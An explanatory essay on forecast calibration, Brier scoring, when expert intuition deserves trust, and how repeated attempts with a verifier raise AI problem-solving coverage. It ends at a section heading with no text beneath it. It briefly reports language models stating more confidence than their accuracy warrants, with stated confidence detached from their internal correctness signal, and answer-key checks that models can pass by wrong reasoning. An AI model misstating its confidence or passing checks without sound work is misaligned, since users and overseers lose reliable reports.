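# How verifiable feedback and repeated attempts separate predictive skill from unverified AI claims

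## What are verifiable feedback and a retry budget?

A probability forecast is a statement of how likely the speaker thinks an event is. Weather services publish these forecasts every day, traders on prediction markets back them with money, and chatbots will give one for almost any question. A reader can learn little from the number alone about how far to rely on it. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and a chatbot gives a 70% chance that a new theory in physics is true. Most people would rightly take an umbrella because of the rain forecast, but it is much less clear what anyone should do with the chatbot's answer.

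A rain forecast from the US National Weather Service gives the probability that at least 0.01 inch of rain or snow will fall at a given place, according to Live Science's *What does a weather report of 30% chance of rain mean?*. A gauge shows by tomorrow night whether tomorrow's forecast came true, so anyone can collect all the days on which a forecaster said 70% and count how many were wet. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) did this for nearly 13 million forecasts from three providers, using two years of readings from 734 American weather stations. When The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when the channel said 80%. The channel's 70% was 14 percentage points too low, but it was still useful because a reader of the study could replace it with 84%.

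Nobody can make that correction for the chatbot's 70%. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues gave eleven models, by now older ones, several sets of questions with known answers. The models were right more often when they stated more confidence, so *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) goes a little too far when it argues that a chatbot's stated confidence only imitates how people express confidence and is not anchored in how often the chatbot is right. But the models were also overconfident, stating 88% confidence on average when 79% of their answers were correct. The gap was widest on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chances at 34.2% on average and were right 9.6% of the time.

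*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers part of an explanation. The models it examined contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that signal is almost entirely separate from the one behind their stated confidence. Judging a new physical theory is hard, and no one has a record of the chatbot's earlier verdicts on new theories and how they turned out. Its 70% might be an excellent estimate, but a stranger has no way to check it without such a record.

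### What feedback is for

Verifiable feedback is information about whether an answer was right that comes from outside the answerer and does not depend on how convincing the answer sounds. A rain gauge provides it for a rain forecast, and a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, provides it for a proof. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains that a proof assistant rejects any proof that is not fully rigorous, whereas a chatbot's reasoning may only sound logical. Applause and a chatbot's assurance that it has double-checked its answer are not verifiable feedback.

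Such feedback can be used to teach the predictor. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Karpathy says an AI system can practise a task if it can start new attempts, make a great many of them, and have each one rewarded automatically. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

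Real events give poor feedback by these standards, even when the outcome is beyond dispute. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, illustrates this with the roll of a die. A model that gives a six one chance in six is exactly right, but if a six comes up, training on that outcome penalizes the model and would have rewarded it for saying 100%. To see how much this matters, Levy trained a small model on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model learned from the true answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and drew a random yes or no with that probability, so a problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of producing a "yes". Levy ran the random version twice, and one run came out closer to the model trained on true answers, while the other came out closer to a model that had learned only how to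 format its reply. For real events, Levy therefore preferred to train on prediction-market prices, which estimate the probability directly. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, but they are traders' opinions, so a model trained on them also learns the traders' mistakes.

A second use is to filter candidate answers, which requires no learning. A system produces candidates, a verifier (whatever accepts or rejects them) removes the failures, and the user sees the rest. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, credits much of the recent progress of AI systems in software and mathematics to loops of this kind, which work because the check is at least partly automatic and can run repeatedly. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by guessing and checking on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. A bad guess does no harm there because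 the check rejects it.

Feedback also lets outsiders audit a track record. Without needing the forecasters' permission, Bickel and colleagues copied forecasts from public websites at six every evening and later compared them with the weather. They found that The Weather Channel's rain predictions for eight and nine days ahead were worse than quoting the average frequency of rain. Viewers could not have seen this in the forecasts themselves, because the bad predictions came from the same company as the good ones, in the same format. Gauges had measured rainfall daily for years, but apparently nobody had used the measurements to fix the long-range forecasts.

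### What counts as another attempt

A retry budget is the number of attempts allowed, and a large one means quite different things depending on what the attempts are.

Repeated attempts may be practice rounds on new questions. A forecaster predicts Tuesday's weather, sees what happens, and then predicts Wednesday's. Daily forecasts for one city at one lead time give 365 rounds a year, while someone who forecasts American presidential elections gets ten rounds in forty years.

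Retries may be further attempts at the same problem before giving a final answer. A Sudoku player can erase a wrong digit, and a mathematician who fails to prove a theorem ninety-nine times has still proved it if the hundredth attempt works.

They may also be attempts that nobody reported. An analyst who makes twenty predictions and later mentions only the three that came true looks more skilled than they are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this kind of omission. It asked chatbots 200 multiple-choice questions, had them state their confidence in each answer, and scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have made the models that most often declined hard questions look better calibrated than they were.

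A problem solver with a verifier can keep trying the same problem, and each attempt may produce the right answer. How much the extra attempts help depends on how good the verifier is. A forecaster has no such feedback before the event. She can revise her forecast of rain all evening, and an AI forecaster can generate fifty forecasts and average them, but neither can check which ones were good until the outcome is known. By then the question is closed, so the only useful retries are forecasts of other events.

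### Scoring a forecaster

Auditing a forecaster requires a way to score probabilities. The usual method comes from Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters were tailoring their forecasts to the scoring scheme instead of reporting what they expected.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

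Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given in forecast i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's original formula adds up the squares for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his figures are double the modern ones.)

If eight of ten predicted events happen, a forecaster who gave each one an 80% chance is off by 0.2 on eight and by 0.8 on two. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64, which add up to 1.60 over the ten forecasts. The score is their average, 0.16, and lower is better. A forecaster who said 100% every time is off by 0 on eight and by 1 on two, and scores 0.20. One who said 50% every time is off by 0.5 on all ten and scores 0.25.

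The first of these forecasters was perfectly calibrated, since events that she gave 80% happened 80% of the time. But she gave every event the same probability, so she showed no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. She knew only the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. A forecaster who said 95% for the eight events that happened and 20% for the two that did not would have scored 0.01.

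The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a method in 1973 for splitting the score into these parts. It starts with the score that forecasting the base rate alone would get (0.16 here), adds a penalty for poor calibration and subtracts a credit for discrimination. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this method to compare teams of AI forecasters whose overall scores may be the same.

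| Forecasts, of which eight in ten come true | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 100% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% every time | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 95% on the eight, 20% on the two | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The best forecaster in the table is slightly worse calibrated than the one who always said 80%. Anyone who knows the base rate can be well calibrated without the knowledge of individual cases that discrimination requires. Ten forecasts are also far too few to establish either calibration or discrimination. Even if each of ten independent events has an 80% chance of happening, exactly eight will happen only about 30% of the time.

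Brier's score also deals with his worry about tailored forecasts, because it is a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Lower scores are better, and she controls only the second term, so she does best by stating q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when stating one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. Many reasonable-looking rules don't meet this condition. If the score averages absolute differences instead of squared ones, a forecaster who believes 70% expects 0.42 if she states 70% but 0.30 if she states 100%.

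A low score alone does not prove skill. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, anyone can score about 0.02 by saying 2% every morning. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of events reflect both how predictable the events were and how good the forecaster was. The usual remedy is to compare each forecaster with the base rate on the same events.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues made a comparison of this sort for fifteen chatbots. A model that guessed at random among four options and honestly said 25% each time would expect to score 0.1875. Five of the fifteen did worse than that. The two best scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The authors stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but those two models are the pair tied at 0.103, so the five that lost to honest guessing are much better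 evidence that knowing answers and knowing one's limits are different abilities. In any case, the test was possible only because its questions had an answer key.

### Claims without an answer key

Many claims have no verifiable feedback, for various reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares sorting tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the second group in each case contains many different kinds. Four conditions in particular are easy to confuse.

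An unchecked claim is one that nobody has verified, and it may be true or false. Scientific American reported that in the first round of First Proof, a test in which AI systems submitted proofs to a group of mathematicians, several solutions seemed credible at first, but experts were questioning them almost as soon as the official answers came out. Any errors in those proofs were there before the experts read them. It is also a mistake to treat a claim as refuted just because nobody has verified it.

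Other claims are slow to check. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a few seconds to propose and years to test. Some claims can't be tested however long we wait, because no outcome could contradict them, such as a promise that the market will recover once confidence returns.

The chatbot's verdict on the new theory could belong to either group. It is slow to check if the theory implies a measurement that some instrument will make in 2030, and impossible to check if nobody has said what would count as the theory being true. A single forecast of a 70% chance of rain is consistent with both a wet day and a dry one, so checking the probabilities requires a run of such forecasts.

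### The thesis and its rivals

The thesis is that predictive skill differs from expert-sounding assertion mainly in how fast and trustworthy the feedback is, and in how many attempts the predictor gets before and after it arrives. This applies to people as well as AI systems. The thesis is partly about where skill comes from and partly about what entitles a stranger to rely on it. These are separate questions, because a forecaster could be brilliant without ever having been scored.

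There are three main rival explanations. The regularity of the domain may matter most. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six AI models 3,000 prediction-market questions with known outcomes and no web search, and the models' scores varied far more from topic to topic than from one Claude model to another. The predictor's ability may matter most instead, as ConfidenceBench might suggest, since the larger model of a generation consistently scored better than the smaller one. Or accountability may matter most, because forecasters say what their audience will hold them to. Bickel and colleagues report that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed viewers would see them as a sign of ignorance.

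## When does practice make an expert's predictions reliable?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experienced professionals. Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick judgments were often very good. Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which quick judgments, including those of professionals, were often wrong. In 2009 they published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a joint paper on when such judgments deserve trust, and reported that they had expected to disagree on many issues but agreed on most.

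Researchers in Klein's tradition, called naturalistic decision making, watch experts at work. The approach grew out of studies of chess masters, who recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces and can therefore see a promising move without working through all the alternatives. Similarly, fire commanders usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and looked for another only if they could not fix its faults. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. When researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses described signs that the medical literature had not yet recorded, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

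Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, called heuristics and biases, prefer to compare experts with a formula. They follow the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about twenty studies in 1954. In those studies, simple statistical formulas almost always predicted outcomes such as academic success more accurately than human judges did, even though the formulas used only part of the judges' information. In a later review of 136 such comparisons, the formulas were more accurate than the judges in 63, about equally accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8.

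The two traditions measure skill differently, so their results are hard to compare. Nobody can rerun a fire with a different commander, and Klein's colleagues usually identify the best commanders by asking other firefighters. Reputation is weaker evidence than a score because it may depend partly on how convincing a commander sounds. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, insist that an expert's superior performance be reproducible. They point out that an astrologer can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars without predicting anything. The nurses are a better example than the commanders because the blood tests provided an independent check.

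### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

A burning building probably gives some sign that it is about to collapse. There is probably no public sign that a particular stock is about to rise, because traders who noticed one would already have bought the stock and pushed up its price. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but good bets pay off over a large number of hands, so players can learn to make them.

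The thesis about feedback and repeated attempts includes the practice condition but not the regular environment. The main question in comparing it with the first rival thesis is whether it must include both.

How much practice an expert needs depends on the skill. A child learns to tell dogs from cats after far fewer than a thousand examples, while a common estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours. Larrick and Feiler note that some grandmasters needed only 3,000. They also warn that researchers got the larger figure by finding experts and counting their hours, so it describes talented people who kept going. The practice also has to remain difficult. A doctor who sees only elementary cases will stop improving long before 10,000 hours.

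Kahneman and Klein doubted that confidence shows whether a hunch is good, because good and bad hunches feel the same to the person having them. People tend to become confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can therefore make them very confident. Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

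As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate. The feedback was still useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on his assessments. Confidence can also mislead listeners. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that by the time executives reach high levels, they are good at making others feel confident in their judgment, even without a strong basis for it.

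Kahneman and Klein also argued that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell which companies will sell more products but not which shares are underpriced. Kahneman thinks this helps explain overconfidence, because an analyst gets plenty of encouraging feedback on short-term judgments and very little on long-term ones, but may feel equally sure of both. An expert's track record on one task is therefore much better evidence of skill at that task than at others in the same job.

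### Which occupations develop skill

Kahneman and Klein drew on a comparison of occupations by the psychologist James Shanteau. He found evidence of real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

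In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) used this pattern to explain why researchers disagreed about expertise. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had mostly looked at fields such as physics, so each group generalized from a different kind of work. He then listed what the successful occupations had in common, including predictable outcomes, repeated tasks, available feedback, and objects of judgment that stay the same while the expert examines them.

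The conditions that favor reliable judgment tend to occur together. A grain inspector judges something that stays the same during the inspection, follows an agreed standard and can send a sample to a laboratory, while a personnel selector has none of these advantages. The comparison is a good guide to where an outsider should expect skill, but it cannot show how much of the inspector's success comes from feedback and how much from grain being easier to judge.

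### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" or "wicked" according to whether they teach people the right things. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that a kind environment gives accurate and reliable feedback, while feedback in a wicked one is missing or biased. Hogarth gives a meteorologist as his example of someone in a kind environment.

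Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) defined a kind environment more broadly, in an abstract quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). They separate the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they use it, and call the environment kind if the two match closely. On this definition, even perfectly accurate feedback can leave someone unprepared if the two settings differ. In one of Kahneman and Klein's examples, a firefighter who has learned from hundreds of house fires may misread a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding.

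Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked learning environment is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them then developed typhoid because he had infected them.

By most standards the physician had excellent feedback. It was external and unambiguous, and it did not depend on how persuasive he was. With each new patient he got more practice, grew more confident and did more harm. But the outcomes were not independent of his predictions. To test his intuition reliably, he would have had to write down the patients' names without touching the patients.

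Selection causes a milder version of this problem. A college admissions officer may eventually learn how the students she admitted performed, but never how those she rejected would have performed. If most of the admitted students do well, she may conclude that she is a good judge of applicants, even if nearly all the applicants would have done well.

### Weather forecasters and physicians

American weather forecasters are the standard example of experts whose probabilities deserve trust, and they have had a great deal of practice. According to Winkler and Murphy's *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1975), US forecasters had been issuing rain probabilities nationwide since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler reviewed the forecasters' everyday work and special experiments. They concluded that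 forecasters could state such probabilities reliably, by which they meant that the probabilities were well calibrated.

A review of calibration research up to 1980 found that weather forecasters were "quite well calibrated" but that people doing a wide variety of other tasks were generally poorly calibrated (summary reprinted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities*, 2023). Forecasters also seemed to avoid overconfidence when they gave a range for tomorrow's temperature, but the reviewers could not tell whether this came from training, experience, special instructions or something about temperature itself.

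Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), report that racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are also well calibrated, and point out that all of these groups receive timely feedback. This supports the thesis, but they all also work on problems with a good deal of regularity, which could also explain their calibration.

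Even in weather forecasting, feedback does not guarantee good probabilities. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations with the weather that followed. The channel's same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were accurate enough to take at face value, but its low forecasts were not. It gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those days.

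The channel's forecasters changed a verbal description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a computer adjusted the probability to match. Bickel and Kim suspect that this procedure caused some of the error. They still credit the human forecasters with considerable skill, because the forecasts became much worse beyond six days, where people rarely intervened. The channel had the readings it needed to correct both its long-range forecasts and its 20% forecasts, but apparently had not used them.

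Physicians have a harder time getting feedback. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a reprint of a well-known 1981 study, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) asked doctors at an outpatient clinic for the probability that each patient had pneumonia. The doctors' probabilities were much too high. Among patients whom they gave nearly a 90% chance, fewer than one in five had the disease. But the doctors had a good sense of which symptoms mattered more than others, both when present and when absent.

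The doctors could somewhat distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it, but their probability estimates were badly calibrated. A doctor may never hear about the patient who goes home and recovers, which would make overestimates hard to notice. She may also prefer to overestimate because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. The result is consistent with both explanations, the first about feedback and the second about accountability.

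### What training with feedback can teach

Experiments can separate the effect of practice from the effect of profession by giving feedback to people who lacked it. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had participants make 200 probability judgments in each of eleven sessions and gave them comprehensive feedback after each session. Participants improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training on some tasks.

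The number of practice rounds mattered much less than one might expect from the thesis. Participants made 2,200 judgments but gained little from the last 2,000. This may be because someone who says 90% but is right 70% of the time can improve a lot just by stating lower probabilities, which she can learn to do from one good summary of her results. A chess master, by contrast, has to learn thousands of separate patterns and can't learn them from a single correction.

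In a study using slides of works of art, Stone and Opel (2000) found that feedback on participants' own performance improved their calibration, while information about the art improved their discrimination. A forecaster who wants to improve both may need to learn about the subject as well as her own errors.

Skill at judging one's own confidence also transfers poorly between tasks. The benefits of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Kelly and Mandel found a similar problem when they tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course took three to four hours and included six calibration tests with feedback. Before and after it, the analysts answered questions about city populations in two formats. In one, they judged a statement true or false and gave their confidence, and in the other,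 they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number.

Across both formats, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 33 percentage points to 19. All of the improvement came from the ranges, which had been far too narrow. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more so after it. Analysts who improved on one format were no more likely to improve on the other.

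Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught analysts to be less confident, which helps overconfident people and harms others. The study had no untrained comparison group, so taking the test a second time might explain some of the change, but it would not easily explain why results on the two formats moved in opposite directions. A forecaster can therefore pass a calibration course and still give poor probabilities on a different type of question, even when the subject is the same.

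### Feedback without regularity

Stock picking is the clearest evidence that feedback alone does not make an expert's predictions reliable. A stock picker can make hundreds of picks a year and check their exact prices every few seconds. Yet Shanteau lists stockbrokers among the poor performers, and Kahneman and Klein regard the future price of an individual stock as nearly unpredictable. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Klein gave brokers' stock picks as an example of judgments that nobody should trust.

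A defender of the thesis could fairly reply that stock prices are poor feedback because, as with Levy's die, they show accurately whether a pick made money but very little about whether it was a good pick. Suppose an investor's method picks winners 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. She would need about 2,500 independent picks for her success rate to be two standard errors above the coin's. If her method were right 70% of the time, 25 picks would be enough.

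More practice can partly make up for weaker regularity. The weaker the regularity, the more rounds of practice a person needs to find it, and in the stock market other traders may remove it before she has practiced enough. But if feedback counts as good only when the environment is regular enough for people to learn from it, then the thesis that good feedback makes predictions reliable already includes the main point of the rival explanation, that reliability depends on a regular environment.

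People can also fail when feedback is immediate and the environment is perfectly regular. In *Expertise*, Collins describes a 1991 experiment by Ball and colleagues in which business students practised buying a company. In the usual version of this problem, the company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any offer that covers it. An offer of $60 loses money on average, though it looks sensible, because the owner accepts it only when the company is worth $60 or less. Such a company is worth an average of $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15. Every positive offer loses money on average for the same reason, so the best offer is $0.

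The students played twenty rounds and saw the result of each one, but only 5 of the 72 learned to offer nothing. Collins treats this as a failure of learning under good conditions, although twenty rounds is much less than the prolonged practice Kahneman and Klein had in mind. The feedback was also less helpful than it seems, because a third of accepted offers make a profit even though offering money loses on average.

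Formulas provide another test because they can reveal regularities that people miss. The table compares four tasks that experts have worked on for many years.

| Task | Regularity | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | Strong | Exact, within a day | Forecasters are well calibrated on the whole |
| Price of one stock | Close to none | Exact, within seconds | Little sign of skill |
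| A student's college grades | Weak | Slow, and missing for rejected applicants | Formulas beat experienced judges |
| Politics years ahead | Disputed | Slow and often ambiguous | Experts do about as well as newspaper readers |

College grades must be at least partly predictable, since a formula predicts them better than people do. People may do worse partly because they lack feedback, while whoever builds the formula can use records of how earlier students did. But consistency also matters. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from a personality test, then built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, even though Goldberg fitted them only to the clinicians' diagnoses, without feedback on which were right. They were more accurate because they gave the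 same answer to the same case every time.

### Why political experts did badly

The best-known test of political expertise is psychologist Philip Tetlock's study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics, then compared the forecasts with what happened. According to Kahneman and Klein, these experienced and highly educated people did no better on long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

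Kahneman and Klein argue that Tetlock's experts forecast poorly because large historical developments are too complex to predict far ahead. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would have been very different, but nobody can say how. If Kahneman and Klein are right, no amount of feedback would have helped the experts.

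However, experts and newspaper readers could tie either because politics contains no useful signs or because the experts never received clear enough feedback to learn the many signs it does contain. Tetlock found that simple rules that projected recent trends did at least as well as the experts. A rule can do this only if the trends contain some information, so politics as a whole is not as unpredictable as a coin toss. This is compatible with Kahneman and Klein's view of the longest forecasts, where trends have the most time to change.

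The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence that people can improve. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and others ran it for a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, most of them less than a year away, and the project graded these forecasts with Brier scores. It randomly assigned some volunteers to receive training and some to work in teams. The training took less than an hour and included starting from the base rate and averaging several estimates. It improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with untrained volunteers over four years.

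Mellers and colleagues found that training and teamwork each improved both calibration and discrimination. Teams let volunteers share information and question one another's reasons, a benefit not included in the thesis. The project also put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams. These "superforecasters", whom researchers now compare with AI systems, remained more accurate in later years, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky.

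Practice and cognitive ability also contributed to accuracy, largely independently of each other. The effect of practice is harder to interpret than that of training because volunteers had some choice over how many questions they answered, and the keenest may have both practised more and read more news. The randomized training avoids this problem and shows improvement most clearly, but it lasted only an hour, so it is not a clean test of whether years of feedback improve predictions.

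The project shows that some political forecasting is a learnable skill, but not that faster feedback would have made Tetlock's experts reliable on events many years away. Nearer events give faster feedback and are also easier to predict, so comparing short-range and long-range forecasts cannot show which of the two explains a difference in accuracy.

Experts can improve their calibration even when events are hard to predict. Bickel and Kim point out that rain becomes harder to predict further ahead, but that calibration need not get worse. Similarly, a political expert who cannot tell which governments will fall can still be well calibrated if she learns how often governments fall and gives that rate as her probability for each one.

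Low predictability is a good explanation for why experts predicted the distant future no better than newspaper readers, but it doesn't explain well why they were overconfident, which Kelly and Mandel list among the findings of Tetlock's study. Slow and ambiguous feedback explains the overconfidence better. An expert who forecasts a war within ten years can say for most of that time that it is still coming, and at the end can claim that it nearly happened.

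Without timely feedback, an expert's audience may determine whether the expert becomes overconfident or underconfident. Kelly and Mandel note that intelligence analysts also receive little timely feedback, but an analysis of more than 2,000 of their forecasts found underconfidence, which was most pronounced where the analysts were likely to face the most pressure to account for their judgments. A commentator may gain attention by sounding sure, while an analyst has more reason to fear blame for a confident mistake. If both regularly saw their stated probabilities compared with outcomes, the commentator would learn to state less extreme probabilities and the analyst more extreme ones.

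## What do more attempts buy when the check is never fooled?

Tetlock's political experts got one attempt at each event, and years could pass before anyone knew the outcome. By contrast, a thief trying to open the three-dial lock on a stolen bicycle can keep trying codes and see immediately whether each one works. The thief doesn't know the code, but there are only 1,000 possibilities and the lock opens only for the right one, so trying them all is certain to work.

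The lock is a verifier with a false acceptance rate of zero, which means it never accepts a wrong answer. Few verifiers are that good, but ordinary multiplication and computer proof checking come close. In both cases, the retry budget is the number of attempts allowed at one problem before giving a final answer.

### The coverage formula

Suppose an AI system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage, the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct, is therefore:

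coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt is nearly useless to someone who sees only one answer. Its coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is 63% after 100 attempts, 95% after 299, and 99.75% after 598. A system with a 0.1% chance per attempt needs 2,995 attempts to reach 95%. When the chance per attempt, p, is small, 95% coverage takes about 3/p attempts.

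On average, the 299 attempts contain three correct answers and 296 wrong ones. Someone who picked one at random would still be right only 1% of the time, so without a verifier the extra attempts don't help. A perfect verifier picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. If there isn't, it rejects every attempt, and the user knows the problem is still unsolved. The user can fully trust an accepted answer even though 99% of the system's attempts are wrong.

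A verifier that is never fooled can still reject correct answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for how often a system submits a correct answer when its verifier makes mistakes. If the verifier accepts correct answers with probability τ and never accepts wrong ones, this reduces to the coverage formula with τp in place of p. A verifier that rejects nine out of ten correct answers therefore raises the number of attempts needed from 299 to 2,995, but any answer it accepts is still right. More attempts can make up for these rejections, but a verifier that accepts wrong answers limits how often the system can submit a correct one, however many attempts it makes.

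### Why real coverage grows more slowly

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard measurements of coverage, taken from language models that attempted the same problems up to 10,000 times each. Coverage rose on all five sets of problems, but much more slowly than the formula would give using the average success rate. The table shows three examples, from MATH (mathematics problems), SWE-bench Lite (real software faults to repair) and CodeContests (programming competition problems).

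| Problems and model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Coverage if all problems were equally hard | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27% | 10 | 96% | 61% |
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 250 | Almost 100% | 56% |
| CodeContests, Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 10,000 | About 86% | 7.1% |

The average success rate is a misleading guide to coverage because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another, so its average success rate is 50%. If it had a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, ten attempts would give 99.9% coverage. Its actual coverage stays at 50% however many attempts it makes.

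Iyengar, who calculated the MATH figures from Brown and colleagues' data, found that the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. If it never solved those 44 and was equally likely to solve each of the other 84, ten attempts would cover about 65% of the set. Differences in difficulty among the 84 can account for the rest of the drop to 61%.

With enough attempts, a model can solve even problems it almost never solves in a single try. Brown and colleagues report that the same model's coverage was 82.9% at 100 attempts and 98.4% at 10,000, which left two problems unsolved. However, a hundred times as many attempts cut the unsolved share only by a factor of eleven. If all the problems had been equally hard, practically none would have remained unsolved after the first 100 attempts.

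Some of the late successes may also be lucky. On MATH, the check compared the final answer with an answer key and did not cover the reasoning, so a model that makes 10,000 attempts may reach the right number by a wrong method. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got the right answer to 57% of the MATH problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. No Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem, where the answer has to be a working program. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training, but it is also much harder to write a working program by accident than to guess the right number.

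The results also bear on the rival explanation that ability matters most, because extra attempts can make up for lower ability up to a point. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem by the cheap DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80, while one attempt per problem by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, solved 26.7% for $51. But ability determines p, and if p is zero, coverage is zero however many attempts the system makes. Adding a second model of similar ability may not help much either. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems, so the two models usually failed on the same problems.

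### Training on the answers that pass

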